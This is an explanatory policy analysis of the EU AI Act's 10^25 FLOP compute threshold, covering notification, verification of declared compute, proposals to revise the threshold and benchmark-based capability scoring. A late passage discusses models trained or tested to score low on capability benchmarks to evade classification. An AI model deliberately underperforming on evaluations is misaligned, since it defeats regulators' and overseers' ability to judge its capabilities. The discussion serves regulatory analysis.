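The Commission did not adopt this idea. A provider can use any method as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions. This leaves providers some choice near the threshold. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, and if the two methods give results on either side of 10^25, the guidelines do not specify which to use. Most models are too far from the threshold for this to matter.

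### When another company modifies a model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. If every one of them became the provider of a new model, a hospital that adapted a model to its own records could have the same duties as the original developer. The European Commission's guidelines therefore treat a company as a new provider only if its training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is further training that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

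The limit is relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.2 trillion tokens of further training if all the parameters change. For Qwen3-8B, it is less than 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still equivalent to a third of the original data, or 12 trillion tokens. Few companies do further training on this scale, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases where a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional.

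If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other model. This can make the rule much stricter for models trained with a lot of compute. If Meta had kept its figures secret, a company would have become the provider of a modified Llama 3.1 405B after training it on about 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5.2 trillion.

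A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model is in the upper tier, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

The one-third rule leaves a gap for models just below 10^25 FLOP. If a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the company has added less than a third of the original compute, so it doesn't normally become a provider, and the original developer hasn't crossed the threshold either. The Commission could still treat this as a significant change, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

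A more serious weakness is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which extra training, using only about 2% of the original compute, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%. The improvement was in a single skill, and the model was tiny by current standards, but a company that improved a model's ability to find security flaws in the same way would also stay far below one third of the original compute. The European Commission says its approach may change as the technology and the market develop.

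### When a provider must notify the Commission

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the threshold. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them, under its guidelines, to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins.

If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. For example, a provider that finalises its plans on 1 March, starts training on 10 March and expects to finish in June must notify by 15 March, about three months before the model is ready. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute in case the plans change.

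The estimate has to include the compute that will be used after pre-training. Suppose a company plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, which is below the threshold. If later training makes up 20% of the total, as it did for DeepSeek's R1, the total will be about 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, and the company should notify at the start.

The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it. Providers that were already training such a model, or planning to, when the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 had two weeks from that date to submit it.

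Erben and colleagues examined when a provider can reasonably be said to know that it will cross the threshold. They identified six possible points:

| Stage | Time before or after training starts | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3–12 months before | The maximum compute available and a rough idea of the design |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | The architecture and the approximate amount of data |
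| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and better estimates |
| Committing resources | Up to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips set aside for it |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after | The final total |

The study recommends notification when the provider commits its resources. By then the provider has a reliable estimate of the training compute but has not yet spent most of the money. Earlier notice would give the Commission more time to prepare, but companies might report models that they later cancelled or made smaller. The study is unclear about exactly when this point comes. Its table puts it no more than two weeks before training, but it suggests three to four weeks elsewhere.

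The Commission learns from an early notification that a model is coming, but learns little about what it will be able to do. Erben and colleagues therefore propose two further reports, one when training is complete and another when the provider has finalised the model. A provider that wants to contest the upper-tier status has the same problem, because it has to submit its arguments with the notification and may have only forecasts to support them.

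The recommended point also assumes that each model has one large training run with a clear beginning. Some developers may instead keep updating the same model indefinitely. In that case, Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider notify the Commission once it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a certain period. The AI Act doesn't specify such a period, but its wording already covers a provider that knows it will cross the threshold later.

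### Checking a declared figure

A provider could avoid the upper tier by underreporting compute or by not reporting a model at all. The Commission can ask for documents and information, and Article 53 requires providers to record the compute, training time and energy consumption of their models. The AI Office can therefore calculate total compute in more than one way and compare the results, for example by checking a provider's figures for tokens and parameters against the number of chips and the electricity they used.

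Comparing the two estimates would expose only crude lies. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach, but even that could be wrong in some cases. If the one-billion-parameter model in the guidelines had used 9 trillion tokens, like Llama-3.2-1B, an honest developer's two estimates would have differed by a factor of 12. Smaller differences are even weaker evidence, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A provider that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would be within that range. The provider also supplies all the figures and could alter them consistently.

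Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, because their billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. This gives an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may also have used the chips for other work. Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Office has a clear legal right to these data, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that model providers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm the figures. Cloud records would be less useful for a company such as Google, which trains its models in its own data centres. A customer could also hide a large run by dividing it among several suppliers.

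A model's performance can also suggest that its developer has understated its training compute. If a model does much better on standard tests than others with the same declared compute, the AI Office could justifiably ask why. But a high score can't prove that the declared figure is false, because the developer may have found a more efficient way to train the model.

Finding models that nobody has declared is harder. Erben and colleagues discuss keeping a register of large computing centres and requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must under money-laundering rules. Authorities could look for unregistered centres using satellite images or energy data. Most of these measures would depend on cooperation with other countries, especially the United States. Monitoring features inside the chips might eventually provide stronger evidence, but the technology wasn't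 ready when the study appeared in 2025.

Employees may be the most practical source of information about training compute for now. Many people work on a large training run, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to those who report breaches of the Act. An employee could reveal a deliberately false figure that the AI Office could not detect from the provider's documents.

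Anyone can count the parameters of a published open-source model, but the files don't show how many tokens the developer trained it on. The open-source exemption also frees developers of models below the upper tier from keeping the technical documentation that records training compute. A developer that wrongly places its model below 10^25 FLOP may therefore believe it doesn't have to keep the records that would reveal the mistake. The AI Office can still ask for information, but it may have to work from incomplete records.

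## Whether the 10^25 threshold still fits

An accurate compute figure is useful only if 10^25 FLOP still separates the most advanced models from the rest. That threshold has not changed since lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Developers spend more on training each year, so models well behind the leaders now cross it, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods also let developers build capable models without reaching the threshold, and that is a reason to lower it.

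### More models above the threshold

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of March 2024, when the Act was about to become law, but only a few that had reached 10^25. The largest in its data were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

Epoch AI, which published those data, has since listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It found another 22 that are probably below the threshold but could be above it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the total is now higher. The list is also approximate. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI had to infer it for some models from their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

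The number of models above ten times the EU threshold is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The researchers projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance and training time, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it much as they had been since 2010, with some adjustment for competition among the leaders. The results depend heavily on investment. The low scenario has 10 models in 2027 and 61 in 2030, while the high scenario has 80 and 528.

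xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP. Its training took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training run has kept growing at its long-term rate of 4.6 times a year, it would be about 7 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, or 700 times the EU threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model trained with 1/700 of the leader's compute is unlikely to match it. The presumption therefore covers more and more models that don't fit the definition.

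This also creates a practical problem for the AI Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, or about one for each model on Epoch AI's list, not counting any released since mid-2025. The unit doesn't have to examine every model equally closely, but any time it spends on older or weaker models leaves less for the leading ones.

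### More capable models below it

The compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling as developers improve their data, model designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues (2024, cited by Erben and colleagues) estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, measured by how well models predict text. At that rate, performance that took 10^25 FLOP would take only about 4.4 × 10^23 three years later. The estimate is uncertain, and the halving time could be as long as 14 months. In that case, the same performance would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a sixth of the threshold.

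Epoch AI checked its method for estimating a model's training compute from its test scores. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, so it performed like a model above the threshold. One such result proves little, because the method also makes errors in the other direction. It estimated that Llama 3.1 405B took 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure is 3.8 × 10^25.

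Erben and colleagues think that training compute is growing faster than efficiency, although they say it would be prohibitively expensive to measure efficiency gains with experiments on the largest models. If they are right, the training compute of the most advanced models will keep rising further above 10^25 FLOP, but which way the threshold should move would still depend on what it is for.

The threshold has to rise over time if the aim is to follow the most advanced models, but it has to fall if the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, as that ability comes to require less compute. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the first aim, but many of the dangers that worry the Commission fit the second better. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a rival releases a better one. It may become less dangerous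 if society develops defences, which Erben and colleagues give as a reason the threshold might rise over time.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would also cover models such as Google's PaLM from 2022, which used a lot of compute inefficiently and is weak by current standards. Lawmakers could exclude models developed before a certain date, but that would complicate the rule. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other powers to regulate capable models that need little compute.

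### Why compute predicts capability less well

When lawmakers chose the threshold, most gains in capability came from pre-training. Developers now have several other ways to improve a model, and the compute total reflects them poorly.

Reasoning at run time is the clearest example of a performance gain that training compute does not measure. Models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they have more time. A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so one with 32 billion active parameters needs about 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 500-token answer and 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer response takes 100 times as much compute, but the model's training total stays the same. Epoch AI does not use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning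 models, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold for them.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the AI Act with a US executive order, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Neither imposes duties based on compute used at run time. The paper also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a frontier-level model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use unusually large amounts of compute at run time. The Commission's guidelines already cover much of this reuse, but they don't count the compute a finished model uses to answer its users.

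Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well, creates a different problem. Its compute counts towards the total, but it can improve some skills with much less compute than pre-training would need. Erben and colleagues say that the later training of DeepSeek's R1 improved its reasoning out of proportion to the compute used, although they warn that this is a single case.

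They also say that if developers stopped training larger base models and only improved old ones in this way, capabilities would rise while total compute barely changed, and no compute threshold could give the Commission early warning. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025, when developers were still building larger clusters of chips for training.

Synthetic data and distillation let a small model benefit from a larger one. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which a model with 125 million parameters scored 63% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. However, small models trained this way seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones. Because the larger model's training compute doesn't count towards a distilled model's official total, the distilled model can be considerably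 more capable than that total suggests.

These techniques make the threshold less reliable for models below it than for models far above it. Building a leading general-purpose model still takes a great deal of pre-training, and the companies with the most compute can use the new techniques too. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP is therefore very likely to be among the most capable, but it is much harder to conclude that one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is not.

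### Who wants to change the threshold

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The only EU developer on Epoch AI's list is France's Mistral, with Mistral Large at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would put both outside the presumption. The two governments have an industrial interest in raising the threshold, but they also have a technical argument, since neither model was close to the largest of mid-2025.

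Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, support revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut it. The two changes would work well together, because if a provider could quickly show that its model was not among the most advanced, the Commission could keep the threshold fairly low without burdening every developer above it. Article 52 already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, so a new procedure would have to be easier to use.

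*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the best-known defence of compute thresholds, treats them as a first filter. It argues that compute is the most suitable measure available for finding models that deserve scrutiny. It accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and says that authorities should not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. A threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results can then inform the choice of safeguards. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study.

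The AI Act partly follows this approach, because the measures a provider takes depend on what its risk assessment finds. But the duties on incidents and cybersecurity apply whatever the result, so a wrongly included company has a heavier burden than it would if the threshold were only a filter.

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a 2025 paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche argue that the compute thresholds depart from the principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another. They also argue that the thresholds may soon be a poor guide to risk because of distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models. They question whether high training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for a model to be risky, and recommend that the AI Office reconsider the thresholds' role. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that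 supported the project or contributed to it, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

The criticism that the compute threshold isn't neutral is fair, because two equally dangerous models can have different duties only because one developer trained more efficiently. But the principle of neutrality doesn't provide a replacement. Capability tests are more neutral, but they can't be run until a model exists. That limitation is a good reason to keep compute as one test among several, though it does little to justify keeping the threshold at 10^25.

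### Three ways to redraw the line

The Commission could choose a higher fixed threshold, a threshold that moves with the largest training run, or a rule that covers only the most advanced models. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of the 33 models on its list. The table shows how many of those 25 each option would have covered.

| Rule | Where the line falls (FLOP) | Models caught |
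|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 10^25 | 25, including two almost exactly on the line |
| Higher fixed number | 10^26 | 2 |
| One tenth of the largest training run | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 |
| Top 20 by compute | About 1.2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Top 10 by compute | About 3.6 × 10^25 | 10 |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to apply, because a developer can compare its plans with a figure it already knows. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. In mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would have met the higher threshold, and the compute estimate for Claude is speculative.

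A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon be out of date as well. Erben and colleagues say that training compute grows four- to five-fold a year, so a threshold has to double about every six months to keep covering the same part of the market. By that reasoning, a threshold set at 10^26 in mid-2025 should have risen to roughly 10^27 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, about as many as it had found above 10^25 in 2025.

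A threshold set relative to the largest training run adjusts automatically as runs grow. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, 11 models are within a factor of ten of the largest (the range across scenarios is 3 to 56), compared with 235 above 10^26 FLOP. However, a single model can shift this threshold. Without Grok-3, the largest run in the table's data would be Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would fall to a tenth of that, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the number of models caught would rise from 6 to 18.

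Developers would also find it harder to plan, because a rival's announcement could change their legal position. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could time or exaggerate their disclosures to influence the threshold. Basing it on the general trend in training compute would reduce both problems, since no single model would have much effect.

Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would give the AI Office a predictable workload. Epoch AI similarly labels a model "frontier" in its database if it was in the top 10 for training compute when it was released. A model keeps that label when larger ones appear, so the total number of frontier models still grows.

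A strict ranking is hard to use as a legal test. A company can't know whether its model is in the top 10 unless it knows its competitors' compute, which most of them keep secret. One developer can also take several places. The ten largest models with estimates on Epoch AI's list come from only six companies, and three of the models are Anthropic's. The ranking would also leave out the eleventh model even if it were almost as capable as the tenth.

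The most workable solution may be to combine these rules. The Commission could decide to cover roughly the top 20 models, work out the corresponding amount of compute, and publish it as a fixed number. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and publishing projected ranges, so that developers planning a training run of two to six months can anticipate changes. Companies would have a definite figure, and the threshold would still keep up with the technology. Like any compute threshold, it would miss small models with dangerous capabilities, so the Commission would still need its power to designate models individually.

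### What the Commission has done

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but the Commission has a lot of discretion over when it applies. The article sets no deadline and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, no formula for automatic adjustment. Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. The first could justify a lower threshold and the second a higher one, so the article doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

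Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object. The article clearly allows the Commission to set a higher number, but it may not allow the Commission to replace the number with a ranking, because that might be a new kind of test rather than an amended threshold.

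EU policymakers began to consider updating the threshold after DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, according to Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' news service. By July, the Commission planned to brief the member states at the European AI Board's 18 September meeting. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, since it could change the threshold on its own.

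The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note seen by MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Work on the criteria for systemic risk ranked lower in the same note. That order is unfortunate, because clearer criteria would help the Commission deal with capable models that no compute threshold catches.

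Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the European Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had asked it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 includes that month's amendments to other parts of the AI Act, but the threshold in Article 51 is still 10^25 FLOP. By early December, there was no sign of a delegated act to change it.

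## Measuring capability and contesting the presumption

The AI Act's test in Article 51(1)(a) is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and training compute is only a proxy for them. Article 3(64) defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so training with more than 10^25 FLOP is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have them.

### A standard that moves

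The European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". Neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies how many models count as the most advanced, or whether the comparison includes models that a developer has tested but not released. Hacker and colleagues point out that this group would be even harder to define if progress stalled, presumably because many models would then perform about equally well.

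It is also unclear whether a model has to match the leaders at most tasks or only at some, such as finding security flaws. An overall comparison seems natural in a chapter about general-purpose models, but many of the dangers that worry the Commission, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, depend on particular skills.

Article 51 requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" for judging capability. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks by delegated act, but there was no sign of such an act by early December 2026. Compute is therefore still the only measure with a numerical threshold.

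### Models below the threshold

As the AI Act is worded, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can be classified as having systemic risk without a Commission decision. Article 51(1)(a) requires high-impact capabilities but doesn't mention compute, and the presumption in Article 51(2) only makes those capabilities easier to prove. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP meets the requirement if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a provider's duties begin as soon as its model meets the requirement.

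The Commission takes a narrower view of the duty to notify. Article 52(1) requires notification whenever a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), however it does so. But according to a footnote in the guidelines, the only triggers until the Commission adopts a delegated act are crossing the compute threshold and making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. In its FAQ, the Commission calls the first route into the tier the "compute threshold condition" and presents designation as the way to bring models below the threshold into it.

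A provider whose very capable model falls below the threshold could therefore have the upper tier's duties without having to tell anyone, and no official test would show whether it had them. The Commission would probably designate such a model under Article 52(4), and the duties would then start when the provider learned of the decision, which would be fairer than applying them retrospectively. However, the guidelines don't bind the EU courts, which could read Article 51 literally.

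### Combining test results in one score

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests how the Commission could measure capability directly. Although written for the Joint Research Centre, the study doesn't represent the Commission's position. Its method gives each model a single score based on several benchmarks and compares it with a reference model's score.

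The first step is to choose the benchmarks. They should test general abilities, be widely accepted and publicly available, and together cover a broad range of skills. They should also be affordable, which the study takes to mean roughly no more than $1,000 and three days of one person's work for each benchmark. A benchmark is no longer useful once it is saturated, meaning that the three best models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. The study proposes six:

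- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each;
- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, short programming tasks;
- 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests models as coding agents;
- a reduced version of MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering.

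The second step is to decide how much weight to give each benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as pupils who do well in physics tend to do well in mathematics, so a single measure of general ability can summarise much of the variation in scores. The method first adjusts for each benchmark's average and spread, so that one with unusually varied scores doesn't dominate the result.

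The researchers tried this on 33 models and the first four benchmarks. The main component, which they interpret as general capability, explained 69% of the variation between models. To score a model, they write each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by the benchmark's weight, add up the four products and subtract 5.25. The weights range from 1.98 for HumanEval to 3.27 for GPQA-diamond.

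The last step is to compare the result with the score of a reference model that only just counts as one of the most advanced. As an illustration only, the study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models with invented benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | Weight | Model A's score (invented) | Points for A | Model B's score (invented) | Points for B |
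|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.85 | 1.68 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| Fixed deduction | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 1.27 | | 0.94 |

Model A would have high-impact capabilities and Model B would not, even though B is better on two of the four benchmarks. If the reference were OpenAI's o1-preview, which scores 2.79, neither would qualify.

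Choosing the reference model is as much a political decision as a technical one. Nine of the 33 models match or exceed GPT-4o's score, but only two match or exceed o1-preview's. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the Commission, but say that o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They recommend updating the reference model and the benchmarks every six months.

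To save money, the proposal would test models in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and only those that also did well enough on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would go on to the expensive agent benchmarks. A simpler version would give each benchmark the same weight, which would make it easier for a company to check its own score. The results would probably be similar, because the four benchmarks were almost equally informative.

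### What a capability score would change

The trial shows that a capability test and the compute threshold can classify the same model differently. Qwen-2.5 72B scores 1.11 and passes the GPT-4o test, although it is below the compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost five times as much compute and is well above the threshold, but it scores only 0.52 and fails the test.

These results depend on rough data. DeepSeek's R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a slightly higher mathematics score than o1-preview, which is hardly credible. The researchers also filled in some missing scores with estimates. They call the trial a proof of concept and say that a real test would have to be much more rigorous.

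The ranking was fairly stable when the inputs changed. Removing any one benchmark reversed the order of about 4% of model pairs, and removing two reversed between 6% and 10%. That is good enough for a general comparison, but small differences matter under a legal threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just behind GPT-4o, and an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it ahead.

A single score can also hide a dangerous capability in one area, because it leaves out 31% of the variation between models, including some of their unusual strengths. The researchers warn that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities. The method therefore suits a reading of the Act that compares models overall, but it could miss a model that matches the leaders only in cybersecurity.

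Companies might try to score low on purpose by training a model to do badly on the benchmarks, or by testing it without the tools and instructions that bring out its best performance. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since customers would see a low score as a sign of a weak model. If the Commission got much better results using the method a provider claimed to have used, the Commission's results would take precedence. It could also use hidden questions. These safeguards are more convincing for question-and-answer tests, where the study fixes the procedure in detail, than for agents, whose results depend heavily on the software around the model.

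### Saturated benchmarks and possible replacements

The proposed benchmarks have aged quickly. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought that HumanEval might no longer separate the leading models and that MMLU-Pro was close to that point. In their trial, o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5, so both benchmarks are probably saturated by now.

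Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that covers AI compliance, reported in 2026 that the top models' MMLU-Pro scores were clustered between the high 80s and 90%. These scores don't meet the study's definition of saturation if the ceiling is 100%. But some benchmark questions have wrong answers in the official key, so the real ceiling may be lower, and the study would let the regulator adjust for this. The best GPQA-diamond score in the trial was 72%, so scores had more room to rise in early 2025, but most of that room has probably gone after nearly two years of progress. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the tasks in training, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

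Saturation makes the formula least useful for comparing the leading models, which is the comparison that matters most under the law. A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a score of 4.90, and any model with at least 90% on each scores more than 3.88. All the leading models would fall within that narrow range, where a few mislabelled questions could decide which of them counts as one of the most advanced.

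The Commission could replace these benchmarks with tests that have no natural ceiling. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Better models score higher, and METR can keep adding longer tasks, although these are expensive to create and to time. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* uses a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels to score a model's capabilities in several cognitive domains, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning. The framework is designed for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but its scores could also show whether a model matches the leading models in one domain but not in others.

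Private benchmarks would reduce the risk that the test questions appeared in a model's training data. But a provider couldn't use them to check its own status, which matters because the duties apply by law.

### Adding tests for harmful behaviour

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a model can be less capable overall than the leading models and still help someone carry out a cyberattack. This companion study for the Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual trigger", which would classify models by both their general capabilities and their results on safety benchmarks. These benchmarks test for specific harms, for example by checking whether a model gives dangerous instructions or tries to deceive people.

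Testing would have two stages. Every general-purpose model would first undergo inexpensive capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded the capability threshold or raised concerns in these checks would then undergo more demanding tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Models intended for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, would also undergo the more demanding tests, even if their general abilities were limited.

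Vanschoren describes several weaknesses in existing safety benchmarks. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only a narrow problem, and many use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Tests for cybersecurity are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, OpenAI's MakeMePay, an AI tries to persuade another AI to send it money, which may reveal little about how the first AI would affect a person. The field also lacks common standards, and fixed tests can miss problems that human experts find when they deliberately attack a model.

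The proposal is also hard to fit into the AI Act. A weaker model that readily produces dangerous content may do badly on a safety benchmark, but the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If the model lacks those capabilities, a bad result can't qualify it as a model with systemic risk, at least under Article 51(1)(a).

Many safety benchmarks measure how well a model resists harmful requests, so a provider can improve its results by training the model to refuse them. But the Commission disregards such safeguards when it decides whether a model belongs in the upper tier, so tests of what the model can do without them would be more relevant to classification. Ordinary safety benchmarks would be more useful for checking whether a provider already in the tier is managing its risks.

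### How a provider contests the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a provider that wants to keep a model above 10^25 FLOP out of the upper tier has to present its case with the notification. It can argue either that the model doesn't have high-impact capabilities, so the presumption is wrong, or that the model has them but, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

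The burden of proof is on the provider. For the first argument, the European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add anything else that affects capability, such as:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the amount of training data and how the provider selected it;
- the training methods;
- the kinds of input and output the model can handle;
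- the tools it will use and the length of text it can process at once.

The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. The presumption should therefore be easier for a provider to rebut if its model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than if it was trained with 10^27.

Providers that notify before training a model can only forecast its capabilities. They can train small versions and extrapolate from the results, but Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that this method is still unreliable. A provider that waits for real results may miss the two-week notification deadline, and the Act doesn't provide for arguments submitted later.

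How strong the evidence must be is open to dispute. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments. In its guidelines, the Commission also requires them to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word appears in the DMA's rules on gatekeepers but not in Article 52, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission's standard is too strict. The pending ByteDance judgment on the DMA may clarify how EU courts interpret "manifestly".

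A provider that contests the presumption must still meet the upper tier's duties while the Commission considers the case. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, whereas the DMA gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a gatekeeper. Before rejecting a challenge, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and allow it to respond. The final decision must include reasons.

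| | If the Commission accepts the arguments | If the Commission rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The model leaves the upper tier | The model stays in the upper tier |
| Duties | They end when the provider learns of the decision | They apply from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) |
| Later changes | The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision or designate the model | Article 52 provides no explicit right to a reassessment |

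Suppose a model crosses the threshold on 1 May and the Commission decides on the provider's arguments on 1 July. The provider is bound by the duties for those two months even if the Commission accepts its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, a provider that ignored the duties while waiting has been in breach since May.

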